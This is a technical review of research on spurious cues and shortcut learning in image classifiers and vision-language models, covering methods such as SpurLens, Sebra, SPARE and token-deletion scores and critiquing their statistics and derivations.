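In the second study, people labelled images for 20 pairs of an object and a cue from COCO. Hosseini and colleagues recalculated the gaps from these labels, and the new gaps correlated with the original ones at r = 0.988. Both calculations apparently used the same top and bottom images and the same model answers, so a close match was likely once people and the detector agreed on most images. The result shows that detection errors change the gaps very little, but not that the cue caused a gap, because a gap that arose by chance would also reappear.

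Neither study checked GPT-4's judgement that a cue is not part of the object, and some of GPT-4's mistakes appear in the class-by-class results. The strongest recognition cue for "carrot" was "vegetable" for all five models, with gaps of 24.9 to 33.6 points. A carrot is a vegetable, so the detector can give a picture a high score because it shows a carrot clearly, and the gap may partly measure how easy the carrot is to see. For "airplane", the strongest cue for four of the five models was "turbine", although a jet engine is part of many airplanes.

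The 100 ImageNet classes also allow a comparison with cues that people had already found. For three models, the strongest recognition cue for "koala" was eucalyptus leaves, which Neuhaus and colleagues had also identified. For "freight car", the strongest cues included cranes, warehouses and roads, but never the graffiti that people had found. For "fireboat", the strongest recognition cue was "tugboat" for four models and "coast guard" for Llama-3.2, rather than the jets of water that people had found. GPT-4 may still have proposed graffiti and jets of water, since the published lists show only the strongest cue for each model.

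Hosseini and colleagues say they aim for precision rather than completeness, so such omissions are compatible with their goal, but the omissions matter to anyone who wants to replace the annotator. A person inspecting pictures can notice an unexpected pattern, even one without a name. GPT-4 proposes cues without seeing any pictures, so it seems unlikely to suggest beads for "leopard".

Using another language model would change many of the candidates. Between 42% and 52% of the proposals from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 closely matched one of GPT-4's. The process also involved some human work. An appendix mentions a manual review of the detector's results for Hard ImageNet.

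### Warnings, removed objects and a test of the encoder

Vision-language models accept instructions, so an obvious remedy is to warn them about the cue. Hosseini and colleagues tried five prompting strategies on three models, measuring recognition on Hard ImageNet and hallucination on Spurious ImageNet.

One prompt named the strongest cue and included a warning that the cue's presence or absence did not determine the answer. With this prompt, the recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL and from 6.2 to 6.9 for LLaVA-v1.6, but shrank from 10.4 to 9.6 for Llama-3.2. Hallucination on cue-only pictures fell from 9.5% to 4.8% for Qwen2-VL, but only from 11.0% to 10.3% for Llama-3.2.

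Asking for a description of the picture first reduced hallucination more consistently, to between 4.0% and 7.6%. But Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-v1.6 then missed more real objects. Without the cue, Qwen2-VL's recognition rate fell from 91.9% to 82.3%, and LLaVA-v1.6's from 85.2% to 72.0%. These two models seem to have become less likely to answer "yes" in general, rather than better at telling an object from its surroundings. Taking a majority vote over three wordings of the question slightly improved both measures, but the gap remained.

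In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues removed the object from the picture. The model's vision encoder, which converts an image into numbers, divides the image into small patches, and the researchers withheld every patch that contained part of the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of Hard ImageNet pictures with the strongest cue and 37.2% of those without it. On COCO, the rates were 35.3% and 15.1%.

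These rates are much higher than on ordinary pictures without the object, partly because incomplete images are unfamiliar to the models. The rest of the scene may also contain several other cues, which would explain why the rate is high even when the strongest cue is missing. Qwen2-VL answered "yes" for 6.6% of completely black images, so some of its errors do not come from the picture.

To find out whether the problem begins in the vision encoder, Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL's encoder without its language model. They averaged the encoder's output over each image and trained a linear classifier to recognise each Hard ImageNet class from that average. They held out the images at both ends of the older ranking to measure the gap. The gap averaged 8.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the full model on the same ranking.

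The two sets of gaps have similar averages but may have different causes, since they correlated at only r = 0.25 across the 15 classes. The new classifiers were also trained on Hard ImageNet photographs, in which objects and cues occur together, so they could have learned to rely on snow to recognise skis even if the encoder represented both clearly. The experiment shows that classifiers can learn such shortcuts from the encoder's output, but it can't show how much of the full model's gap comes from them.

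### Attributes and captions

Some methods adapt models like CLIP to a new task by adding short descriptions of each class, called attributes. A language model asked to describe a mountain bike may list trees and a road as well as wheels. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, removed such spurious attributes, about 6% of the total, by hand from the lists used by two methods. This raised accuracy on classes not used in training from 65.3% to 67.7% for one method and from 66.1% to 67.7% for the other, averaged over four datasets.

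Telling the language model to focus on the object itself reduced the share of spurious attributes only from 6.06% to 5.76%. Tian and colleagues therefore proposed Spurious Attribute Probing (SAP), in which a multimodal language model first separates core attributes from the rest. SAP then uses a concept bottleneck model, which makes its decisions from named attributes, to find which of the remaining attributes have a strong influence, and counts those as spurious.

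In their analysis, "sea" and "lake" strongly influenced predictions of "fireboat", and "grass" and "path" did the same for "park bench". This resembles how Singla and Feizi select units by their contribution to a class, except that the attributes already have names. SpurLens instead selects a cue by the change in accuracy. This is closer to the failure that matters in use, but chance can affect which cue is selected.

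*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidate cues from image captions instead of proposing them in advance. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. The model under test then ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person". *SPELUNKA* then subtracts each extracted item's frequency in the whole collection from its frequency among the top-ranked images. The method needs no correct answers to compare against, so it works for image search, where accuracy may have no clear meaning.

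They also show that a biased captioner can still give the right direction. If it mentions an item with probability α when the item is present and β when it is absent, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) · true difference

Suppose smiles appear in 50% of the top images and 30% of the collection, and the captioner has α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. It will report smiles in 35% of the top images and 25% of the collection. The observed difference is 10 points instead of 20, but it has the right sign.

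The result assumes that α and β are the same throughout the collection. Smiles could be equally common near the top of the ranking and overall, at 30%, while the captioner detected 80% of those near the top and 60% of those overall. It would then report smiles in 31% and 25% of images, and the 6-point difference would come entirely from the captioner. Parent and colleagues report similar results with other captioning models, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since captioners may share the same errors.

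A model called AIMv2 ranked the pictures in FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for the query "person". Asian women were 18.7 points more common in the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, and Asian men 16.9 points more common. The test was repeated on UTKFace to see whether such patterns came from the models rather than from one dataset. Across the models compared, 14 of 15 associations kept the same direction.

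These results are also a reason to be cautious about ranking images by CLIP similarity. In one CLIP model's top results for "person", the share of Asian men was 6.9 percentage points higher than in the collection, although every picture showed a person. Ranking otter pictures by similarity to "water" could likewise order them partly by something other than water.

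## Does the order in which a network learns images reveal their spurious cues?

A network goes through its training images many times, and each full pass is an epoch. It gets some images right after one or two epochs and others much later. If water is easier to learn than the shape of an otter, the network should learn the swimming otters before the otters on land. Sorting the otter pictures by when the network learns them would then put those with the most spuriosity at the top. Nobody would have to inspect neural features or think of "water" in advance.

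### Early mistakes as a sign of a missing cue

The first methods built on this idea divided the images into two groups. Learning from Failure (Nam et al., 2020) trained two networks. The first gave extra weight to images that were easy to learn, which increased its reliance on easy cues, and the second gave extra weight to images that were hard for the first. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trained one network for a few epochs, then trained a second with extra copies of the images the first still got wrong added to the training set. The first network's training must stop early because a large network eventually memorises nearly all its training images, including the exceptions.

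The outcome depends on when the first network stops training, and one extra epoch can change which cue does more damage. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) reports results on UrbanCars, an artificial dataset with two planted cues. City cars usually appear against a city background beside an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars against a rural background beside an animal such as a cow. When the first network stopped after one epoch, the final network lost 8.1 points of accuracy on cars with an unusual background and 13.3 on cars with an unusual object. When the first network stopped after two epochs, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

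### Why the groups separate early

Yang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, images with and without a spurious cue become separable early in training. They treat each image as the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and random noise, and analyse a network with one hidden layer. At first such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of training steps. For two classes, the contributions to a class's score are proportional to

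core feature: (size of core feature)² · (images in the class) / n

spurious feature: (size of spurious feature)² · (images in the class with it − images in the other class with it) / n

where n is the total number of images.

In an invented dataset of 500 otters and 500 marmots, 475 otters are in water and 25 on land, while 475 marmots are on land and 25 in water. If the squared size is 1 for the animal and 4 for the background, the otter's body contributes 1 · 500/1,000 = 0.5 to the otter score, water contributes 4 · (475 − 25)/1,000 = 1.8, and land contributes −1.8. An otter in water therefore scores 2.3 and an otter on land −1.3. In these first steps, the network moves towards the right answer for otters in water and towards "marmot" for otters on land.

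If the squared size of the background were only 0.25, the scores would be about 0.61 and 0.39, and noise could easily hide the difference. The cue must therefore be prominent and much more common in one class than in the other. The proof also assumes a wide network and many training images, and it covers most but not all images in each group.

A second result is that if the spurious feature varies less relative to its size than the core feature does, the network's output on most images soon depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. This condition is plausible for otters, because water looks much the same in many photographs while otters change shape as they move.

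Yang and colleagues turned the theory into a method called SPARE, which clusters the images of each class by the network's early outputs and then samples more often from the small clusters. They tested it on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. By the eighth epoch, one cluster of insect pictures showed green leaves, and the network was classifying many frogs as insects. After labelling the backgrounds by hand, they found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice. This is good evidence that early outputs can reveal a natural cue, although a person had to inspect clusters from several epochs to recognise it.

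### How Sebra turns learning order into a ranking

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from a few groups to a full ranking. It assumes that images are easier to learn the more spurious cues they contain, and calls this "hardness-spuriosity symmetry".

In the example given for Sebra, a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass in daylight, and most camels stand in a desert at night. The network first learns to use the background. Once it has learned the pictures that fit this rule, Sebra removes them, and the network learns to use the lighting instead. After Sebra removes the pictures that fit the lighting rule, the network learns to recognise the animals. Sebra ranks the pictures by the order in which it removes them. This sequence is not guaranteed. After the first removal, the remaining cows stand in deserts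 and the remaining camels on grass, so with only two classes the network could still use the background by reversing its rule.

In each epoch, Sebra checks the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of each remaining image. If the probability is above a threshold (0.75 for UrbanCars), Sebra counts the image as learned, adds it to the ranking for its class, and never trains on it again. Sebra ranks images that cross the threshold in the same epoch from highest probability to lowest. It then trains the network on the remaining images, with more weight on the easier ones.

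The weight u of an image depends on its loss L, which is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Sebra chooses u to minimise

u · L + b · (u ln u − u)

where b is a positive constant. Without the second term, the minimum would be u = 0 for every image, and the network would learn nothing. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

L + b · ln u = 0, so u = exp(−L/b)

The second derivative is b/u, which is positive, so this is a minimum. Since L = −ln p, the weight also equals p^(1/b). When b = 1, the weight is the probability of the correct class. A loss of 0.1 then gives a weight of about 0.90, and a loss of 2.3 gives about 0.10. Kappiyath and colleagues call this step upweighting, but no weight exceeds 1, so it reduces the influence of hard images.

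They also present the minimised expression as a conserved quantity, whatever the loss. Substituting the solution gives −b · u, which is −0.90 for the first image and −0.10 for the second, so the expression is not constant. The formula for the weight does not depend on this claim.

The derivation has another gap at very high losses. The original objective keeps an image in training if u · L is at least a constant λ, but this product rises and then falls as the loss increases. With b = 1, it is 0.09 at a loss of 0.1, 0.37 at a loss of 1, 0.23 at 2.3 and 0.03 at 5. If λ were 0.2, the rule would remove the image with a loss of 0.1, as intended, but also the one with a loss of 5, whose correct class has a predicted probability below 1%.

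The product equals λ at two losses, and the paper's appendix solves for only one of them. That solution gives the simple threshold on the probability, so every image with a probability below it stays in training, however high its loss. An image with a loss of 5, for example, stays with a weight of only 0.007. Images that never cross the threshold go at the end of the ranking.

### How well the ranks match known cues

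UrbanCars and CelebA have labels for their cues, so Kappiyath and colleagues could check the rankings directly. In this version of CelebA, the task is to recognise a smile, and the spurious cues are gender and age. The reference order starts with images that show both usual cues, then those with only the stronger one, then those with only the weaker one, and finally those with neither. Kendall's tau measures agreement with this order by comparing pairs of images. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order.

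BAR, a set of photographs of six actions such as climbing and fishing, has no such labels. Each action usually takes place in one setting, such as a rock wall for climbing, but the test images all show unusual settings. Kappiyath and colleagues trained one model on the lowest-ranked images and another on the highest-ranked ones, then subtracted the second model's test accuracy from the first's. A good ranking should give a large difference.

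| Ranking | UrbanCars, tau | CelebA, tau | BAR, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Order in ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.14 | 4.55 |
| Neural features, labelled by people | 0.40 | 0.38 | 28.88 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 | 32.32 |

The order in which ordinary training learned the images was barely better than random. Removing images once they were learned raised tau on UrbanCars from 0.12 to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it to 0.85. Ordinary training probably ranks images poorly because the easiest cue slows the learning of everything else, so the remaining images do not separate in a clear order.

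Sebra's large lead over neural features may come partly from how tau treats ties. Kappiyath and colleagues use a version called tau-b. Suppose each of two independent cues appears in 95% of a class's images, which is roughly how skewed UrbanCars is. About 82% of image pairs then fall within a single group and are tied in the reference order. A ranking that gives every image its own place has no ties, so its tau-b cannot exceed about 0.43 even if it puts all the groups in the right order.

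If the neural-feature ranking had no ties, its 0.40 was therefore close to the maximum. Sebra's 0.85 would be possible only if many images shared a rank, for example because the network learned them in the same epoch. The paper doesn't explain how it handled ties. On BAR, where this problem doesn't arise, Sebra's lead was only 3.4 points.

### Choosing pairs for contrastive training

Kappiyath and colleagues then used the ranks to train a less biased network with contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of positive pairs of images together and pushes those of negative pairs apart. Each image forms a negative pair with an image of the same class and rank, because the two probably share spurious cues, and a positive pair with an image of the same class further down the list, which probably has fewer of them. For example, the representation of a cow on grass moves towards that of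 a cow in a desert and away from that of another cow on grass.

With one positive and one negative pair, the loss is

−ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the similarities of the positive and negative pairs, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference between them. (It is unrelated to Kendall's tau.) If τ is 0.1 and the cow on grass has a similarity of 0.2 to the desert cow and 0.6 to the other cow on grass, the loss is about 4.0. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is about 0.02. The negative pair also shows two cows, so pushing those images apart could weaken the core cue. The network therefore also trains on the ordinary classification loss.

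For UrbanCars and CelebA, the next table gives the average drop in accuracy on images where the first cue, the second cue or both are unusual, compared with accuracy on the usual mixture of images. For ImageNet, it gives the drop when a watermark covers part of each picture. Only Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs cue labels for the training images. Debian, a 2022 method, searches for a bias by looking for groups with unequal error rates.

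| Method | UrbanCars, points lost | CelebA, points lost | BAR, accuracy (%) | ImageNet with watermark, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.9 | 22.8 | 68.0 | 26.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 31.1 | 22.6 | 68.3 | 17.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 20.5 | 26.8 | 68.1 | 15.7 |
| Debian | 31.4 | 22.6 | 69.9 | 20.0 |
| Sebra | 10.6 | 9.8 | 75.4 | 14.8 |
| Group DRO | 10.3 | 5.8 | – | – |

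Sebra came close to Group DRO on UrbanCars without using labels for the training images. The averages obscure differences between cues. On CelebA, the accuracy loss for an unusual gender fell from 22.7 points with ordinary training to 2.2, but the loss for an unusual age rose from 2.0 to 6.9. Accuracy on the usual mixture of images also fell, from 97.6% to 92.5% on UrbanCars and from 96.4% to 88.6% on CelebA.

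The gains on ImageNet were less consistent. Many carton pictures have a watermark, so ordinary training makes a network more likely to answer "carton" when it sees one. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for the ordinary network and by 25 for the one trained with Sebra. The accuracy loss on ImageNet-9, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fell from 5.5 to 3.2 points with Sebra. The loss on drawings and other artistic renditions fell only from 56.0 to 54.8 points. Standard ImageNet accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 74.9%.

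A full ranking may not be necessary for such gains. Yang and colleagues report that on UrbanCars, SPARE, which uses only clusters, lost 5.3 points of accuracy for an unusual background, 3.1 for an unusual object and 8.9 for both. Sebra lost 6.5, 7.8 and 17.3 points. Kappiyath and colleagues did not include SPARE in their comparison. SPARE's figures are not quite consistent, however. Under the paper's definition, an average accuracy of 96.6% and a largest loss of 8.9 points should give a worst-group accuracy of 87.7%, but the paper reports 76.9%.

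Sebra also needs some human labels in practice. Kappiyath and colleagues chose its settings for UrbanCars and CelebA using a small validation set with labelled cues. They did not use cue labels for BAR, so that result is better evidence of how Sebra would perform on a dataset with unknown cues.

### Late learning has other causes

To support their assumption, Kappiyath and colleagues show that the training loss on UrbanCars falls quickly for images with the usual cues and slowly for those without them. UrbanCars suits the assumption because its planted cues are strong and its images otherwise vary little. A network may learn an ordinary photograph slowly for reasons unrelated to spurious cues.

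One such reason is a wrong label. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, a 2021 paper on removing unneeded training images, describes the examples with the largest early errors as "often noisy or difficult". Kappiyath and colleagues found mislabelled and unusual images at the bottom of Sebra's rankings for another set of ImageNet classes. They present this as a way to clean a dataset, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the bottom of the list to show otters on land. In a class of 1,300 images, a 5% error rate would mean 65 wrong labels, enough to fill the bottom fifty places.

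A whole group of correctly labelled images can also be slow to learn. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that some groups are more complex for a model than others, even when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut. For instance, if young otters looked less alike than adults, a network could learn them later even when both appeared in water equally often.

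### When the cue is harder to learn than the object

Some spurious cues are hard to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, studied them with a measure called prediction depth. At each layer of a trained network, they classify an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the answer stays the same. If the first three layers give "marmot" and every later layer gives "otter", the depth is 4. Easy images have a low depth, and networks tend to learn them early.

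The researchers built images by placing one picture above another. Either picture alone predicted the label perfectly, but the researchers treated the lower one as the core cue and the upper one as spurious. In one version, the lower picture showed a coat or a dress (mean depth 3.9) and the upper one showed a handwritten 0 or 1 (mean depth 2.2). Blanking out the digit cut accuracy to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. In another version, the upper picture showed an airplane or a car (mean depth 6.8). Accuracy was still 99.0% with that picture blanked out, so the network had not relied on it.

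A ranking by learning order would miss the airplanes and cars, which does no harm if the network doesn't use them. But the coat or dress was always in full view in this experiment, and a network may use a difficult cue when the object is hard to recognise.

Difficulty also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task where a network sorts digits into even and odd, and a white patch appears in one corner for even digits and in another for odd ones. A simple fully connected network learned to use the patch's position. A network that processes small pieces of the image without regard to position could not, so the patch was harmless to it. A ranking from one network can therefore be wrong for another trained on the same images.

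Chest X-rays are a more realistic case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in the picture predicts the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues found a mean depth of about 53 layers in a dataset whose sick patients all had drains, and 75 when none of them did. The network's AUC for telling sick patients from healthy ones was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not. A peak at shallow depths was visible after the first epoch, but heatmaps were needed to show that the network was using drains and other irrelevant marks. Patients with drains may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse, which could explain some of the difference.

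Depth only roughly indicates where a network handles a cue. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for shortcuts. Earlier layers typically helped encode the spurious cue, while later ones caused the network to lose the core cue. An early peak is therefore a reason to investigate, but its absence does not rule out a shortcut.

### A harmful cue that leaves the order unchanged

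The strongest evidence against the premise is that some cues cause errors even though they are too weak to affect the learning order. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a network on CelebA to tell men from women. In the training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network came to rely on glasses, and its accuracy on women with glasses fell sharply. Yet when they sorted the training images by the network's error early in training, the men with glasses were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. Methods based on early mistakes could not find the men with glasses even when they made up half of the men.

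In Waterbirds, by contrast, most images with the usual background were in the easier half. One would expect this from the theory of Yang and colleagues, since each background is far more common in one class than in the other. In Hard ImageNet, much as in the glasses example, images with and without the cues were spread across the whole range of difficulty. Its classes all have very strong spurious cues, so an even spread can occur in the kind of natural photographs that rankings are meant for.

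Mulchandani and Kim then examined which images make a network rely on a cue. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they drew a line through 100 images of one class, 2% of that class. When these were the images whose objects were easiest to recognise, the network used the line at first but later stopped, and it made almost no errors when the line appeared on another class. When they were the hardest images, the network kept using the line and misclassified almost every image of the other class that had the line. This held even for the faintest line they tried.

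Early learning can therefore be misleading, because the network may stop using a cue it learned early by the end of training, and the images that contribute most to lasting reliance on a cue may be among the last it learns. In the glasses experiment, removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not help.

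The images learned last may therefore need to be kept in one dataset and removed from another. In Waterbirds they are mostly birds on the unusual background, which a developer would want to keep, while in the glasses experiment they include the images of men with glasses that cause the problem. Mulchandani and Kim needed cue labels to choose which images to remove from Waterbirds, but in the glasses experiment removing the hardest images of each class worked without them. A developer who doesn't know how strong the cue is can't tell from the order alone whether to keep or remove the last images.

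### What an auditor can learn from an unnamed ranking

For someone checking a dataset or a model, a ranking by learning order is mainly a quick way to choose which images to look at. Ranking UrbanCars with Sebra took five minutes on one graphics card, compared with 32 minutes for ordinary training. In Sebra's rankings, Kappiyath and colleagues noticed watermarks on cartons, deep water around sharks and trees behind jackfruit. They also found cues that the makers of two artificial datasets had not intended, such as car colour in UrbanCars. A language model that proposes cues from class names might not have suggested car colour.

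The position of a single image is much less informative. An image near the top may show an otter in water, or just a large, clear otter. One near the bottom may show an otter on land, a partly hidden otter or no otter at all. An auditor who notices a possible cue can use an object detector to check whether it is more common near the top, and can alter only the cue to test whether the finished network relies on it.

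If the cue is equally common throughout the list, the auditor still cannot conclude that the network ignores it, because the men with glasses were also spread evenly.

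## Which cues do the rankings miss?

A ranking by spuriosity can mislead an auditor in several ways, each of which needs its own audit. It may sort otter pictures by water even though the model being tested ignores water. It misses any cue for which the auditor has no neural feature, name or detector. And if almost every image of a class shows the cue, the images at the bottom of the list are there because of scoring errors rather than because they lack the cue.

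### A cue that the model does not use

The spurious gap can reflect other differences between photographs, so two newer methods test whether a trained model relies on a cue by examining which parts of each image it uses.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, take advantage of how these networks read an image. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts a picture into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It also accepts an incomplete set of tokens, so researchers can delete a patch instead of covering it with grey or noise. Kang and colleagues delete one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

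influence of token k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

They then compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box, which ImageNet supplies, with those outside it:

average score = mean influence outside the box / mean influence inside it

maximum score = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside it

A score above 1 means that the surroundings count for more than the object.

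The two scores can conflict for the same picture. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a picture shows an otter. Deleting the most influential token in the box lowers its confidence to 84%, and deleting the most influential water token outside the box lowers it to 81%. The maximum score is 0.09 / 0.06 = 1.5. If the 50 tokens in the box have a mean influence of 0.004 and the 146 outside have a mean of 0.002, the average score is 0.002 / 0.004 = 0.5. But the influences add up to 0.29 outside the box and 0.20 inside it, so the average score can understate the effect of a large background.

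Kang and colleagues tested three models with the same architecture on 26,317 ImageNet validation images that all three classified correctly. They left out images in which the box covered nearly the whole image. The mean maximum score was 0.64 for a model trained on labels in the usual way, 0.35 for DINO, which first learned its features without labels, and 0.68 for MAE, which first learned to fill in missing parts of images. The training method therefore affected where the evidence came from.

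In the model trained on labels, the classes with the highest mean scores were "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35). The puck result fits the earlier finding by Neuhaus and colleagues that a network had never learned to recognise a puck. These objects are often tiny, so few tokens fall inside the box.

Evidence outside the box is not always spurious. For the class "rapeseed", some boxes mark a few plants and others the whole field, so yellow flowers count as core in one image and spurious in another. Evidence inside the box can also be spurious, such as the water around a swimming otter.

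Deleting one token at a time also underestimates the influence of a cue that covers much of the image. If 100 tokens show water, deleting one leaves the model with 99. On average, masking the most influential token lowered the confidence of the model trained on labels by 6 percentage points, and masking the top 20 tokens lowered it by 20 points.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against known spurious cues. They compared the scores with a noise test on 4,375 images. For 59.5 to 79.5% of the images, the two methods agreed on whether the score exceeded 1. This is weak support, because two unrelated tests that each flag a fifth of the images would agree on 68%.

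### Maps for a known attribute

A bounding box can't separate the object from a cue that overlaps it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box with two extra networks. One learns the audited network's task from data in which the suspected cue is balanced across the classes. The other learns to predict the cue, such as the land or water background in Waterbirds.

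For each test image, each of the three networks produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to its prediction. Achara and colleagues divide each heatmap into a grid, typically 56 by 56 cells, and rank the cells by strength. They use the balanced network's ranks to predict the ranks of the audited and cue networks, then subtract the predicted ranks from the actual ones. If the two sets of differences correlate, the audited network favours the same regions as the cue network for reasons that the task does not explain.

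The correlation is a sum over the R cells of the grid:

correlation = (1 / (R − 1)) · Σ z₁(i) · z₂(i)

Here z₁(i) and z₂(i) are the standardised leftovers for cell i. The cells with a positive product form the shortcut contribution map. Swapping the balanced and cue networks in the same calculation gives a task contribution map.

The product of two negative numbers is also positive, so a cell can appear on the shortcut map because both networks gave it less weight than expected. Achara and colleagues point out this limitation.

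The researchers grouped the maps into eight recurring patterns and tested whether they could use the patterns to find errors. The networks were trained on deliberately biased versions of five datasets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of a balanced test set, then used the patterns to select the riskiest 20% of images in the other half. These images accounted for between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network.

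Random selection would find 20% of the errors, but this is a weak baseline. Combinations of label and attribute that were rare in training make up half of the balanced test set. If all errors fell in that half, an auditor who knew each image's label and attribute could find 40% of them by choosing the same number of images at random from it. Nine of the ten results exceeded 40%, two of them by only 0.2 points.

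The maps are less convincing as proof that a network relies on a shortcut. On Waterbirds, masking the eighth of the image with the strongest task contributions lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 18.5 points. Masking the eighth with the strongest shortcut contributions raised accuracy by 1.1 points and barely changed the accuracy difference between the best and worst groups. Most of the background was still visible, however, so the network may still have used it. Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions inside the network reduced the difference from 41.6 to about 32 points, but the two changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated.

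The method can examine only an attribute that someone already suspects and has labelled. It also needs enough images of the rare combinations to train the balanced network, and these images are the hardest to find.

### A cue with no neuron, name or box

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, does not require a suspected attribute. As Achara and colleagues describe it, SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image, shrinks the heatmaps to a low resolution and clusters them. A person then inspects the clusters. The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

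Suppose clustering 1,000 heatmaps for cartons groups together 80 that are bright in the lower right corner. An auditor can open those 80 pictures and may find a watermark that nobody thought to look for. Clustering alone can't separate shortcuts from core cues, so an auditor has to inspect the pictures. Whether the clusters can serve as group labels for retraining is a separate question.

SpRAy suits cues that appear in a recognisable place, but is much less likely to reveal a cue spread thinly over the whole picture. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies cues that are spread out in this way and are also nearly impossible to see. A camera leaves faint traces in the pixels that depend on its model and settings. JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, also leaves faint traces.

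These traces can help predict what a picture shows, because people photograph different things in different ways. Among about 40 million web images with camera data, pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of birds differed from pictures of kitchens in exposure time.

To measure the effect of compression, Stojnić and colleagues classify a test image by a vote among the labelled images with the most similar features. In one run, the labelled images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image, and all others are compressed differently. The other run reverses this. A model that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both runs, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression affects the classification.

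They also created the shortcut deliberately by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. A proportion p of the training images received their class's setting, and the rest received a random one. As p increased, compression interfered more with the trained network's answers. At high values of p, accuracy on ordinary images fell. The network also became better at detecting resizing, aperture and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Only the compression differed between these training sets, so the results are strong evidence that linking compression to class causes a network to rely on faint traces.

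ImageNet's natural link between class and compression is much weaker. Cramér's V, which measures association between categories from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. In the controlled experiment, V was roughly equal to p, so ImageNet's link corresponds to a p of about 5%, which should do little harm to ordinary accuracy.

Even these values are partly due to chance. With K classes, n images and fewer compression settings than classes, the standard formula gives about √((K − 1) / n) when compression setting and class are unrelated. This is 0.028 for ImageNet and about 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, which has roughly 14 million images. Subtracting this part on the V² scale leaves 0.038 and 0.055, so the link is still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

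Links between caption topic and camera settings may matter more. Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on three web samples of 6.4 million images each. In a sample with the natural mixture, the association between caption topic and camera settings was V = 0.255. Raising V to 0.396 consistently increased the interference from camera type, and lowering it to 0.166 tended to reduce it.

An auditor can test for compression traces by saving the same pictures at several quality levels and counting how many predictions change. Camera traces are harder to imitate, so a test for them needs photographs of similar subjects from different cameras. Training a ResNet-50 with colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced its sensitivity to both kinds of trace. This training also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, although it may help with sketches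 for other reasons.

### Reading cues from the weights

Neural PCA can find cues that no single unit represents, but only in the last layer before the output. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) follows combinations of activity through all the layers of a vision transformer.

They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the calculations inside the transformer. At each layer it may activate only a few entries from a dictionary of 6,144, which encourages each entry to represent one recognisable concept. Once the transcoder is trained, its weights give the strength of the connection from an earlier concept s to a later concept t:

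weight from s to t = (output vectors of s, summed over the layers between) · (input vector of t)

The weight between two concepts can be large even if they are almost never active in the same image. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by the proportion of cases in which both are active. They call the resulting network of concepts a global concept circuit.

To check whether these connections matter, they replaced the ten most important concepts for a class with their average activations. Mean accuracy over 50 classes fell from 60% to 22% for CLIP, from 70% to 44% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and from 76% to 62% for DINO. Replacing random concepts changed accuracy much less, though it unexpectedly raised CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 66%.

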